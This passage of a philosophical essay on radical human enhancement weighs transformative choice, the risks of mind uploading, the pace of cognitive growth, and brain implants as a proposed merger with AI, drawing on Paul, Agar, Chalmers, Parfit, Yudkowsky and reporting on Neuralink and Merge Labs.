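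Becoming superintelligent would almost certainly be transformative. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, borrow a comparison from Bostrom, who asks readers to imagine a being as far beyond them as they are beyond beetles. Losing a leg may also transform a person, they say, but a patient facing amputation can read what many amputees have said about it. There are no such accounts of having an IQ of 500, because nobody has ever had one.

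### Why the calculation stalls

On the standard account of rational choice, a person calculates the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. She then picks the option with the highest expected value. A farmer can do this roughly when he decides whether to insure a barn, because he knows what the barn is worth to him.

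Paul argues that the teacher can't put a value on life as a superintelligence. This is worse than not knowing the odds, since a man at the races doesn't know which horse will win but does know what £100 would mean to him. Lyreskog and McKeown compare the teacher to a game show contestant who must choose between two closed boxes of money. The contestant can tell that one box is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, and that the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud one, but none of this information helps him choose.

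The argument doesn't favour staying human. Paul says that you can't rationally turn the vampires down either, if your reason is what the life would be like, because you don't know what you would be missing. Being served by a superintelligence for fifty years might also be transformative, and nobody has done that. The teacher could at least try it for a fortnight and then send the servant away, though she would learn little in that time about what decades of service would do to her.

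Paul's argument covers only choices that people make by imagining how each life would feel from the inside. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book, Bykvist (2015) notes that Paul sets aside morality, virtue and mere happiness. Someone could therefore refuse to become a vampire because she thinks it wrong to be one, without knowing how it feels. The teacher could likewise refuse to grow because she had promised her sister not to.

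Bykvist also doubts that the argument works even for the choices it does cover. If an experience is good for someone because she will like it, she only needs to know whether she will like it. People choose films this way, trusting a friend with similar taste who won't give away the plot. *Rational preference in transformative experiences* makes the related objection that Paul treats values as things a person must be able to imagine and doesn't engage properly with more traditional decision theory. On one traditional view, the numbers assigned to options only represent which ones a person prefers, and she may prefer one life to another without being able to picture both.

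Paul suggests near the end of her book that only some features of an experience may matter to its value. Bykvist thinks that someone who has known sleepless nights and devotion to a vulnerable person may already know enough about parenthood to judge it roughly. Similarly, the teacher knows what it is like to finally understand a proof, and to be lonely. She can roughly estimate the value of a superintelligent life if those feelings account for most of what is good and bad in it, but not if the best of it lies in emotions that no human brain can produce, as Bostrom thinks possible.

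### What the vampires' word is worth

If the teacher can't imagine the new life, she could ask people who are living it. Paul accepts that people should consider such evidence but doubts that it can settle the matter. Her example is Sally, who has always believed that having a child would make her happy but decides against it only because studies suggest that childless people are happier. Paul thinks Sally gives up some of her autonomy. Bykvist disagrees, because Sally wants to be happy and is using the best information she has. *Arguing with the Vampire* (Bloom 2019) also explores how far data about other people should guide the decision.

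Bykvist seems to be right about Sally, but vampires are less reliable witnesses than parents. Paul notes that they have a reputation for lying, and that the bite might distort what they want. Suppose it makes everyone love being a vampire, however bad the life is by human standards. Their praise would then be sincere, but it wouldn't be evidence that the life is good. You could learn from it that you would be glad afterwards, but not whether you should want to become someone who is glad to be a vampire.

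Agar's work on enhancement is mostly about this second difficulty. According to Blackford, Agar defines a transformative change as one that alters someone's mental or physical characteristics in a way that "warrants a significant change" in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. For example, an enhanced Danaher might quite reasonably stop caring about his long bicycle ride. He would then have lost something he valued, even if he hadn't misunderstood anything.

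Agar illustrates the idea with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells it, the victims keep all their memories but acquire the aliens' values. They no longer love anyone or want anything much, feel far better for it, and try to recruit everyone else. The film shows why a crowd of happy converts might alarm an onlooker, though it is an imperfect illustration because the aliens, like Gandhi's pill, change people's values without giving them a reason. The reviewer replies that white segregationists in the American South similarly saw civil rights campaigners as brainwashed people who threatened everything they valued. So the teacher shouldn't assume that the converts are wrong just because their values horrify her.

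### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's solution is that you should ask whether you want to discover what life as a vampire is like and who you would become, rather than whether that life would be good. You can answer this question now, because you already know how much you value discovery. Lyreskog and McKeown accept that radical enhancement could be rational for someone whose main aim was to explore new states of mind, but they say its advocates rarely give this reason.

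Bykvist replies that many normal people, including himself, don't care about discovery for its own sake, and that it would be odd to call them irrational. Discovery is also a poor guide for people who do care about it. The teacher could find out what it is like to be superintelligent, to be a dolphin, or to spend thirty years alone in a lighthouse, and she can't decide between these based on a love of discovery alone. If she chose superintelligence because it seemed likely to be better than the lighthouse, she would be relying on the sort of estimate that Paul says she can't make.

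The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people often acquire new values by working towards them, which she calls aspiration. A man who takes a class in classical music may not enjoy the music yet, but he has some idea that it is worth enjoying. He listens, gets bored, asks his teacher what he is missing, and gradually comes to hear it. He doesn't have to know the full value of music when he signs up, because he will learn more at each stage and can adjust his aim. On this account, Paul makes the choice look more mysterious than it usually is by treating it as a single decision made just before the bite.

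Edna Ullmann-Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, had written about such choices in 2006. She called a decision "opting" when the person making it knows that it will transform her and that she can't undo it, and when the life she turned down continues to haunt her. She told the story of a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. His earlier self would have been dismayed by this result, so it is hard to say whether his earlier or later judgment should determine if he chose well.

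Opting is only one way people change this much. Ullmann-Margalit also discussed converting, a dramatic change of outlook like finding God, and drifting, in which someone makes a series of small choices and notices only later that they have added up to a different life. Many people might become superintelligent by drifting. The teacher could accept a better memory to learn her pupils' names, then faster reading to get through her marking, and never face a choice that felt like Dracula's offer. Someone who handed her thinking over to a servant a little at a time would also be drifting.

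### Giving each self a share of the decision

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should value each option by taking a weighted average of what it is worth to her at different times. Past selves can count too, but a simple example needs only the present self and one future self.

Suppose that staying human is worth 10 to the teacher now and, because she would change very little, 10 to her future self as well. Becoming superintelligent is worth only 2 to her now, since she would lose much of what she loves, but 50 to her superintelligent self. The 50 could be an average, for example if she thinks that self is equally likely to value its life at 10 or at 90. If she gives her present self a weight of w and her future self a weight of 1 − w, changing is worth 2w + 50(1 − w), or 50 − 48w.

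| Weight on present self | Value of staying | Value of changing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 38 |
| 50% | 10 | 26 |
| 75% | 10 | 14 |
| 83.3% (five-sixths) | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.8 |

The teacher should change unless she gives her present self more than five-sixths of the weight. Someone who agreed with Parfit that concern should follow psychological links might weight the future self by the share of links that survive. In the example of 20 doublings, 36% of the links survive, so the present self would get about 74% of the weight and the teacher should change. She should stay as she is only if fewer than a fifth of the links would survive, which would take 32 doublings at the same invented rate of loss.

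All of this assumes that 50 on the superintelligent self's scale means the same as 50 on hers. The two scales may differ, as temperature scales do, where 50 degrees Fahrenheit is colder than 20 degrees Celsius. If one of the superintelligent self's points is worth only a fifth of one of hers, its 50 equals 10 on her scale, and staying scores higher as long as she gives her present self any weight. If one of its points is worth two of hers, changing scores higher unless she gives her present self about 92% of the weight.

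Pettigrew suggests lining up the two selves' scales by finding something that matters equally to both. This seems reasonable for a man about to become a father, since the difference between a broken leg and a sound one probably matters about as much to him before the birth as after it. A similar fixed point is harder to find for the teacher and an upload that has no legs, never gets tired and can switch off pain. The two selves are likely to share fewer fixed points when the enhancement is more radical.

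Weighted averages also favour future selves who are easy to delight. Suppose a pill would make the teacher love polishing spoons so much that she valued a lifetime of it at 10,000. She now dreads the prospect and rates it at −50. Even if she gave her present self 99% of the weight, the pill would score 50.5, about five times as much as staying as she is. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) separates the risk of regret from the risks of changing one's values and of becoming someone one now thinks morally objectionable. The teacher would never regret taking the spoon pill, but most people would still refuse it.

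The teacher could respond by refusing to count any future self whose values she couldn't respect. That would rule out the spoon polisher and the murderous Gandhi. It might also rule out a superintelligence whose values were better than hers but beyond her current understanding.

### An adventure without a guide

Blackford thinks people manage most transformative choices reasonably well. They train as doctors and have children knowing that their values will change, and many want to change. He adds that liberal societies often benefit from failing to foresee such changes. If our ancestors had known that many sexual taboos would lose their force, they might have prevented it, and most of us are glad they didn't.

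He uses Callard's terms to explain why radical enhancement is different. A medical student can watch doctors at work, ask them about the night shifts and get some idea of which of her present values she will lose. Someone considering radical enhancement now has no such model to follow. She is more like a young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself", which Callard counts as adventure rather than aspiration. Even this comparison understates the difference, since the American can read about Europe beforehand and come home afterwards.

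The first volunteers would change this. If her cousin became superintelligent, the teacher could see whether he still rang his mother and kept promises he had made before the change. His conduct would be better evidence than his enthusiasm, because she could judge it by values she already had. Several volunteers would be more useful than one, for the same reason engineers would need many trial copies of an upload.

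But people who volunteer for something like this probably enjoy discovery more than most, so their happiness would be a better guide for other adventurers than for someone who loves her routine. Their experience would also help only people who planned to go about as far as they had, so the first person to go further would have no one else's experience to rely on.

Lyreskog and McKeown discuss a real case in which explorers went first. Many astronauts have described a profound change of outlook after seeing the Earth from space, and later astronauts could read or hear what earlier ones had said. Those reports reduced the uncertainty but don't seem to have made the experience any less transformative. Not every astronaut benefited. Buzz Aldrin, one of the first two people to walk on the Moon, came home with no sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. Lyreskog and McKeown don't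 want to ban transformative enhancements, since people are free to become parents, which is also transformative. They would prefer that anyone considering one decide with the help of a group, as some families do when they plan for children or care for someone with dementia.

### Searle's wager

Suppose the teacher decides she would like the superintelligent life but has to upload to get it. She might not be there to enjoy it. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) treats this as a bet, which he names after the philosopher John Searle. Searle argued that computers can't think. He imagined himself in a closed room, answering questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook that told him which symbols to write. People outside would believe he understood Chinese, although he didn't understand a word. If computers are like the man in the room, uploading would kill the teacher and leave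 an upload that talks just as she did but has no conscious thoughts.

Agar assumes that uploading destroys the brain, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| | The upload is conscious and is her | The upload isn't conscious |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | She lives with modest enhancements but misses greater ones | She lives with modest enhancements and has escaped death |
| She uploads | She lives with a vastly greater mind | She is dead |

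In *Humanity's End*, Agar claimed that any chance of death was enough to make uploading irrational. The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that this principle couldn't guide anyone, because too many actions, such as crossing a road, might kill us. According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar conceded this and agreed that the size of the risk matters.

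Someone may be 80% sure that computers can think and argue for it with great confidence, but Agar still believes that a 20% chance that they can't, or even a smaller one, should put her off uploading. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers her a bet in which she wins a small sum of money if her favourite philosophical theories are true and dies if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything in the world is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. Agar's bet also leaves out the main reason for uploading, because its prize is small and the uploader hopes for an enormous one.

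Whether she should upload depends heavily on how good a successful upload would be compared with her alternatives. Let p be the chance that uploading kills her, and count death as worth 0. If staying is worth S and a successful upload is worth U, she should upload when (1 − p)U is greater than S, or when U is more than 1/(1 − p) times S. At a 10% risk, life as an upload needs to be worth only about 1.11 times as much as staying, and at Agar's 20%, only 1.25 times.

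Agar thinks medicine will probably overcome ageing before anyone can upload a mind, so a person who refused to upload could expect a very long and healthy life. He makes an exception for someone who would otherwise die soon, as with the car heading for a cliff. Danaher points out that the decision depends on which treatments exist when the person has to choose, not on which technology was likely to come first. A benevolent superintelligence that already kept the person healthy would remove the doubt about whether treatments would be available, making the wager stronger than in Agar's original setting.

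Agar also thinks the extra benefits of uploading are worth less than they sound. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would already let the teacher live for centuries, learn languages easily and play better bridge. But in Agar's lottery, the larger prize is 100 times less likely than the smaller one. At a 20% risk, a closer comparison is a certain $1 million against an 80% chance of $100 million. Many people would take that gamble, though far fewer would if losing meant death.

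Levy replied that people who had already lived for centuries with better minds might not be satisfied with what satisfies us. A man of fifty with no interest in bridge may sensibly learn it because he expects to enjoy it when he retires. Agar answered that the man can do this because he knows roughly what retirement is like and how bridge would fit into it. Agar and Levy disagree about which self should judge what the prize is worth, which is also Pettigrew's question. If the teacher uses the earlier figures and gives her present self 80% of the weight, becoming superintelligent is worth 11.6 to her, compared with 10 for staying as she is. She should then accept a risk of death of up to about 14%, so she should upload at a 10% risk but not at Agar's 20%. With equal weights, she should accept up to about 62%.

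She may have no good way to find out what the risk is. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that the scientific evidence doesn't justify any view about whether an AI could be conscious, and that both sides overestimate what it shows. The risk might also rise with the amount of enhancement. Agar notes that the brain's fastest processes, such as those that keep us from falling over, are unconscious, and wonders whether thoughts can run too fast to be conscious. Engineers could slow the upload down to be safe, but it would then lose one of its main advantages.

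The first volunteers couldn't show her whether she would remain conscious, however well they behaved. They would claim to be conscious with the same conviction even if Searle were right and they were not. Agar considers a more cautious test, in which surgeons replace only the part of the brain that does arithmetic and then ask the patient whether multiplying feels any different. He doubts that she would notice a change, because she would be conscious of the answer either way. If surgeons kept replacing parts, he thinks, her mind might shrink as it does in Alzheimer's disease, but she couldn't notice the loss because she would still perform every task perfectly.

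## The same growth overnight or over a thousand years

Agar worries that if a brain were replaced part by part, the mind could shrink away without its owner noticing. Yet most advice on enhancement, including Blackford's, is to change slowly, which raises the question of what slowness would protect.

Suppose the teacher becomes an upload and doubles her capacity every 50 years, which is growth of about 1.4% a year. After 1,000 years, or 20 doublings, she has about a million times her original capacity. At 3% a year, she would get there in about 470 years. A colleague who teaches physics goes through the same 20 doublings in a single night. They end up with equally large minds, so if the colleague has made a mistake that the teacher avoided, it must concern the pace.

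### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines that engineers replace the brain of a man called Dave with silicon circuits, 1% a month for 100 months. Each circuit does exactly what the replaced tissue did, so Dave behaves as he always has and says that nothing has changed.

Dave's consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or last throughout the replacement. If it vanished when one particular circuit was installed, the engineers could repeat the experiment with that circuit divided into ten smaller parts, and then divide those. Eventually they would find either that consciousness faded over several steps or that replacing a single neuron ended it, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely. Agar fears that consciousness would fade. Chalmers finds this implausible too, because a half-replaced Dave might see only in black and white while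 believing that he saw in colour. Some people with brain damage do insist that they can see when they are blind, but unlike Dave, they walk into furniture.

The argument about identity works the same way. Dave after one month is surely still Dave, since changing 1% of a brain could hardly end someone's existence. The same is true of each later month, so the silicon Dave at the end is the original Dave. Chalmers then can't see why replacing the neurons over a few hours should differ in principle from doing it over years, or why minutes should differ from hours. In the limiting case, the engineers replace the whole brain at once.

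If the argument works all the way, the colleague survives her night as surely as the teacher survives her thousand years, which is awkward for anyone who recommends slowness. Someone who thinks that slow change is safe and instant change is fatal has to stop the argument somewhere. Chalmers thinks the best place is just before the end, where the intermediate stages disappear. If a ship's owners replace its planks one by one, they still have the same ship, even if they finish within minutes, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Parfit, though, compared a surgeon who replaces a brain with copies of its parts, one hundredth at a time, with a surgeon who takes out all hundred parts before putting in the copies. The resulting brains are exactly alike, and he found it hard to believe that the order of the work could decide whether the patient lived.

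Even if the intermediate stages matter, they need not last long. Twenty doublings in eight hours take 24 minutes each, and the colleague could stay awake for all of them. Chalmers regards an unbroken stream of consciousness as an extremely strong basis for saying that a person has survived. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before letting anyone scan and destroy his brain. In a 2009 survey, 931 philosophers considered a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person and rebuilds her elsewhere from new matter. Of these, 38% leaned towards the view that she survives and 31% towards the view that she dies.

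Growth differs from replacement, though, because each doubling changes how the teacher's mind works, while Dave's circuits leave his mind working as it did before. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a change to a wholly different mental architecture, provided it happened one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. He may be right about survival, but under those conditions the last stage could still have almost nothing in common with the first.

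### Parfit and Greta Garbo

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines surgeons performing one of a range of operations on him, which he calls the Combined Spectrum. At one end, they do nothing. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with cells like those the film star Greta Garbo had at 30, and he wakes up with some apparent memories of her life and a liking for acting. Further along, more of the cells match hers. At the far end, the surgeons destroy his brain and body and build an exact copy of Garbo out of new matter.

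The person at the near end is Parfit and the person at the far end clearly isn't, but each case differs from its neighbour by only a few cells and a trait or two. If the question "Will that be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer, there must be two neighbouring operations such that he would survive one and die in the other, although nobody could ever find out which two. Parfit thinks it more plausible that the question has no answer in the middle cases. We could know everything that will happen to his body and mind, and would only have to decide how to describe it. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he compares this to learning that some trees on a hill can be called a copse. Someone who already knew about the trees would learn only how the word is used.

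Suppose that the man went through these alternative operations in order, over a thousand years. Parfit accepts that a body can keep existing through a long series of small replacements, as the ship does. Each stage could also remember the previous one. He would have survived by the usual tests of continuity, but with Garbo's memories, tastes and habits and none of his own. His present self would have little to look forward to in that, even if we called it survival.

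Parfit had earlier described imaginary beings who live like this. Their bodies last forever but change slowly, and their memories, ambitions and characters persist only for limited periods. They could call themselves immortal, but he thought it would be more useful for them to say of the distant past, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self."

Each doubling destroys the same number of links at any speed. In the earlier invented example, 36% of the teacher's links to her original self survive 20 doublings, whether those take a night or a millennium. But she may lose more links over a millennium for other reasons. If she also lost 1% of the remaining links each year, only about one in 65,000 would be left at the end. An upload needn't forget anything, but in 1,000 years she would finish her book, run out of the plans she started with and make others. Her colleague, who grows overnight,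 wakes up remembering last night's supper and still meaning to ring her brother. By Parfit's measure, the colleague may be much closer to her original self than the teacher is to hers.

Gradual growth therefore ensures an unbroken chain of stages, which a person may need in order to survive. It doesn't ensure that the first and last stages are much alike. It also gives each self time to consider the next, although Gandhi's successive selves could have spent a decade considering each pill and still ended with a murderer.

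### The eudaimonic rate

Yudkowsky's reasons for growing slowly have more to do with enjoying life than with surviving. He writes of a "eudaimonic rate", from the Greek for flourishing, applying the phrase to growth in intelligence in *Amputation of Destiny* and to self-improvement in general in *Free to Optimize*. In the latter, he says he usually tries to think of ways to change people's surroundings before changing the people. Both essays belong to his series on fun theory, and neither gives a number for the rate.

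*Fun Theory* discusses the worry that greatly enhanced minds would be bored by every challenge now known. This suggests an upper limit on the rate of growth. There may be puzzles that would delight a mind twice as large as a human one, and others suited to a mind 100 or 10,000 times as large. The colleague skips all of these in one night, while the teacher has 50 years at each level.

The lower limit comes from getting used to things. Studies have found that lottery winners are not much happier than other people a few months or years after winning. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky asks whether someone could stay ahead of it by improving her life again before each improvement wore off. He also considers removing the treadmill from the mind, but suspects that good things feel good partly by comparison with lesser ones, and that removing it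 would be dangerously close to removing boredom. A reader replied that the two differ, because boredom comes from reading the same book every day, while the treadmill means getting a new book every day and no longer feeling pleased.

Improvements that have to be noticeable may also have to keep getting larger. According to Weber's law, people notice a change in something like brightness only when it is a large enough fraction of the starting level. One more candle is obvious in a room with two, but not in a room with 200. Larger minds might also form larger memories, and so need room in proportion to their size. Both are reasons to expect a person to want to grow by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount.

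### Running out of atoms

Growth by a fixed percentage can't go on for very long. Yudkowsky supposes that the value of a life rises with the cube of brain size, so doubling the brain's size makes the life eight times as valuable. Someone who wants a 2% improvement every year then needs a brain ten times as large every 350 years. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and he calculates that she would run out of them in around 28,000 years. His calculation starts from a single atom. Starting from a human brain, which contains about 10²⁶ atoms, shortens the time to about 19,000 years.

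If ability rises only in proportion to a mind's resources, she reaches the limit much sooner. She may also reach other limits before she runs out of atoms. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could make computing power about 10¹² times as effective for AI, possibly more. Nobody knows whether an upload would have similar room for improvement, but the figure gives an idea of how long growth might last without extra hardware.

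| Limit | Room for growth | Time at 3% a year | Time if doubling every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² times | 930 years | 2,000 years |
| All the atoms in the Sun | 10³¹ times | 2,400 years | 5,100 years |
| All the atoms in the observable universe | 10⁵⁴ times | 4,200 years | 9,000 years |

The last row greatly overstates how much she could reach, since nothing travels faster than light and after 4,200 years she could have reached only things within 4,200 light years. This hardly matters, because at 3% a year, having the whole observable universe instead of the Sun would give her only another 1,800 years of growth.

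The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. If pleasure depended only on a number stored in the brain, for instance, 64 bits could record nearly 7,500 years of 10% annual increases, and longer numbers would allow more. But nobody knows whether storing a larger number would make anyone feel better. If it did, the teacher wouldn't need a larger mind, and someone who stayed human could ask their superintelligence for the same treatment.

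The teacher could keep growing far longer if she were content with a fixed improvement each year. If she added one human brain's worth of capacity annually, the atoms in the Sun would last about 10³¹ years, but by the thousandth year she would be improving by only 0.1% a year, perhaps too little to notice. Two of Yudkowsky's readers described alternatives that require no overall growth. One suggested turning a stereo down too slowly to hear the difference, then turning it up again in pleasant steps. The other thought a life that went up and down would satisfy him, because he remembered past peaks too poorly to need each new one to be higher.

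If growth gives the teacher's life its purpose, then at 3% a year she will need another purpose within a few thousand years, which is the problem her colleague faced on the first morning. But that is a long time away, and few people turn down a job they would love because it ends in retirement. Yudkowsky says that he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. A century from now, he would be able to see another century ahead, and he wonders whether that should be enough. He still hopes that physics will turn out to allow an endless life.

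### What waiting allows and what it costs

A slow pace gives mistakes time to show. If a fault in the third doubling took 20 years to make the teacher cruel, her friends could find out before the fourth. With the same fault, her colleague would have gone through 17 more doublings by morning. But sudden changes are easier to see. Everyone would notice if the colleague became cruel overnight, whereas the teacher's friends might miss a slight hardening each decade, especially if they were changing too.

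Whether growth is slow also depends on whose time is measured. An upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through 50 years in 18 days and the whole thousand years in one year. That would be long enough for many faults to appear, and for her to enjoy the puzzles at each level. It would not help her friendships unless her friends sped up with her. If they all doubled together every 50 years by the ordinary calendar, none of them would have to slow down to talk to the others. The colleague's brother has only one evening to decide whether to go with her.

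People who grow slowly can learn from those a step ahead, as long as some people go first without waiting for anyone else's report. A reader of *Continuous Improvement* expected most people to try changes to their brains "the way we try drugs today", after a small minority had taken the big risks.

Waiting also carries a risk of death. Bostrom estimates that people would live for about 1,000 years on average without lethal diseases, which implies roughly a one-in-1,000 chance each year of dying from something else. At that rate, the teacher has about a 37% chance of completing her thousand years, or 63% if she grows at 3% and needs only 470. Saved copies and a careful superintelligence could make accidental death much rarer. Without such protection, the colleague could accept quite a high risk in growing overnight and still be more likely to reach the millionfold mind, although the teacher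 would at least have had the centuries along the way.

### Whoever grows fastest

Someone can overshadow the rest without becoming a Mind immediately, as the reader of *Amputation of Destiny* expected, or having a eudaimonic rate that is "really really fast". After 470 years, a neighbour who grows at 3% a year will be about 1,600 times as capable as the teacher, who grows at 1.4%. He might solve in an afternoon the problems she was looking forward to working on for the next century, and he could probably overrule her whenever he liked.

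She might hurry to keep up with him, even if doubling every 50 years suited her best. How hard it is to prevent such a race depends on what people want. If nearly everyone prefers to go slowly as long as the others do, seeing how fast the others are growing may be enough to prevent it. If many would rather be ahead, they will have a reason to break any promise to go slowly, and someone will have to enforce it.

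They could agree on a common limit on growth, such as 3% a year. It would restrict a power over other people as well as a private pleasure. A speed limit also holds back good drivers for everyone else's sake, so a limit on growth is less odd than the reader thought. It would require a much greater sacrifice than a speed limit, though, since a person who could have had a vast mind tomorrow would have to wait centuries.

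The limit would also be hard to police. Inspectors could count an upload's computers, but if Forethought's estimate for AI applied to uploads, the upload could become enormously more capable on the same machines. Small amounts of cheating would also add up. If someone secretly grew at 4% a year while everyone else kept to 3%, they would be 2.6 times as capable as the others after a century and 125 times as capable after 500 years.

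Separate communities would let people grow at different rates without holding anyone back. The fast growers could move away, much as Yudkowsky wants to keep new superintelligences off the humans' playing field. Those who stayed would still have problems to solve, as long as they didn't ask the others for the answers. This might preserve their sense of purpose, but it wouldn't protect them if the others came back. After about 2,400 years of growing at 3% a year, each fast grower would want all the atoms in a star like the Sun, and the slow community's star would be one possible source.

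A guardian, such as Yudkowsky's superintelligence without experiences, could enforce either arrangement and would catch cheats better than human inspectors could. But it would have to stay more capable than anyone it supervised, perhaps for a thousand years, and during that time nobody could resist it. People would be growing, but they would also be in the care of a superintelligence that decided how fast they could grow. It would lose that power once people could match it. If it had kept their abilities close until then, nobody would be far enough ahead of the others to need holding back.

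## Brain implants and merger with AI as a middle path

Some technologists who build AI and brain implants hope to avoid the choice between growth and care by merging people with machines. A person would keep her living brain and connect it to a machine that thinks far faster than she does, and the greater mind would be partly hers.

### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. That year he told a conference that even a benign AI would leave people so far behind that they would be like its pets, and he didn't love the idea of being a house cat. Swetlitz, in *Sam Altman’s Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers*, describes Musk's aim as augmenting human abilities so that mankind doesn't become obsolete. Musk thinks the main obstacle is the slow connection between people and computers. He said in 2017 that computers can exchange a trillion bits a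 second, while a person tapping on a phone manages about ten. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.) He said in 2019 that with a fast enough link, people could "go along for the ride".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called merging with AI "probably our best-case scenario" in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and he wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then loads a larger one.

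In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s tiny robots will connect computers in the cloud to the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our reasoning. AI would then be an extension of people instead of their competitor, and by 2045 people would have expanded their minds by a factor of many millions.

Altman's argument from conflict is weaker than it looks, because connecting two parties doesn't give them the same goals, and two merged people could still fight each other. He also uses "merge" broadly enough to cover both putting electrodes in our brains and a future in which "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Someone whose best friend is a chatbot is still an ordinary human served by an AI. Altman thinks the merge has already begun, but his evidence is that phones tell people what to do,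 social media feeds determine how they feel, and he himself became addicted to the internet. If those are early stages of a merger, people seem to have less control over it than the machines do.

The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with Altman's May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people". The essay and the statement are compatible if a merger only means having better tools, but that kind of merger won't make anyone equal to the machines.

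### What the implants can do now

Neuralink's robot sews fine threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Software turns the activity of nearby neurons into cursor movements. Vance's magazine article *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016. Until he got his implant in January 2024, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth.

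Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Reuters, and more than 30 by November. That month, it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental.

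Engineers often measure how well someone controls a cursor by asking them to click whichever square lights up in a grid. Picking one square out of 1,024 conveys as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, or 10 bits, so one correct click a second comes to about 10 bits a second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three people using earlier implants in a Stanford study managed between 1.4 and 3.7 bits a second in 2017. In October 2026, Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 in a post that ETV Bharat (2026) quotes. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, according to the company's figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. Neuralink says its record beats most able-bodied people, but nobody has independently checked this.

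Another Neuralink trial aims to restore speech. iXBT (2026) reports that one participant produced 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8%. It also describes a man who can no longer move or speak because of ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. He thinks the words "Hey, Neuralink" and then a task, and an AI agent called Grok takes control of his computer to carry it out. He has also used the implant to call his wife. According to CHIP Polska (2026), only one participant has tried these features, and Neuralink hasn't published detailed figures on their speed or reliability.

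Altman has since co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026. Bain Capital led the investment, but OpenAI put in the most money and may send an observer to board meetings. Altman sits on the board in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the two companies will develop AI models together.

Merge Labs wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that the company plans to read the brain with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres deep, compared with a few millimetres for today's electrodes. Proteins inside the neurons would make their activity easier to detect. Gene therapy would probably be needed to deliver these proteins, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

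### Ten bits a second

Musk has predicted that implants will beat the old records by orders of magnitude. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a reason to doubt this that doesn't depend on the electrodes. They estimate that people act at about 10 bits a second whatever they are doing. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for people playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. By the same method, the participant who produced 75 words a minute was sending about 6 bits a second.

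The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly all of what reaches it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest he could use a telephone instead of an implant.

A better device wouldn't remove this limit. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims over 200 bits a second for the company's implant on a benchmark the company designed, but that figure measures the device's capacity rather than how much a person has to send. A painter might object that she could send a whole picture at once if a machine could read it from her mind. Zheng and Meister would answer that the picture is much less detailed than it feels, as she would probably discover if she pictured a building and tried to count its windows.

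Sending information into the brain faster has a similar problem, because the slow part is understanding it. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, and that a large part of the brain is devoted to making sense of them. A student who can't follow a textbook on quantum gravity won't follow it any better if the text reaches the brain in a thousandth of a second.

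A machine also couldn't simply write the knowledge into her neurons, because her brain and her teacher's represent the same equation differently. She might learn to interpret a new stream of signals, but Bostrom asks why engineers wouldn't put the same information on a screen. To make her understand faster, they would have to upgrade almost everything in her brain that she uses to understand. He says this amounts to building a complete artificial mind, which would work just as well outside her head.

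### A quicker way to give orders

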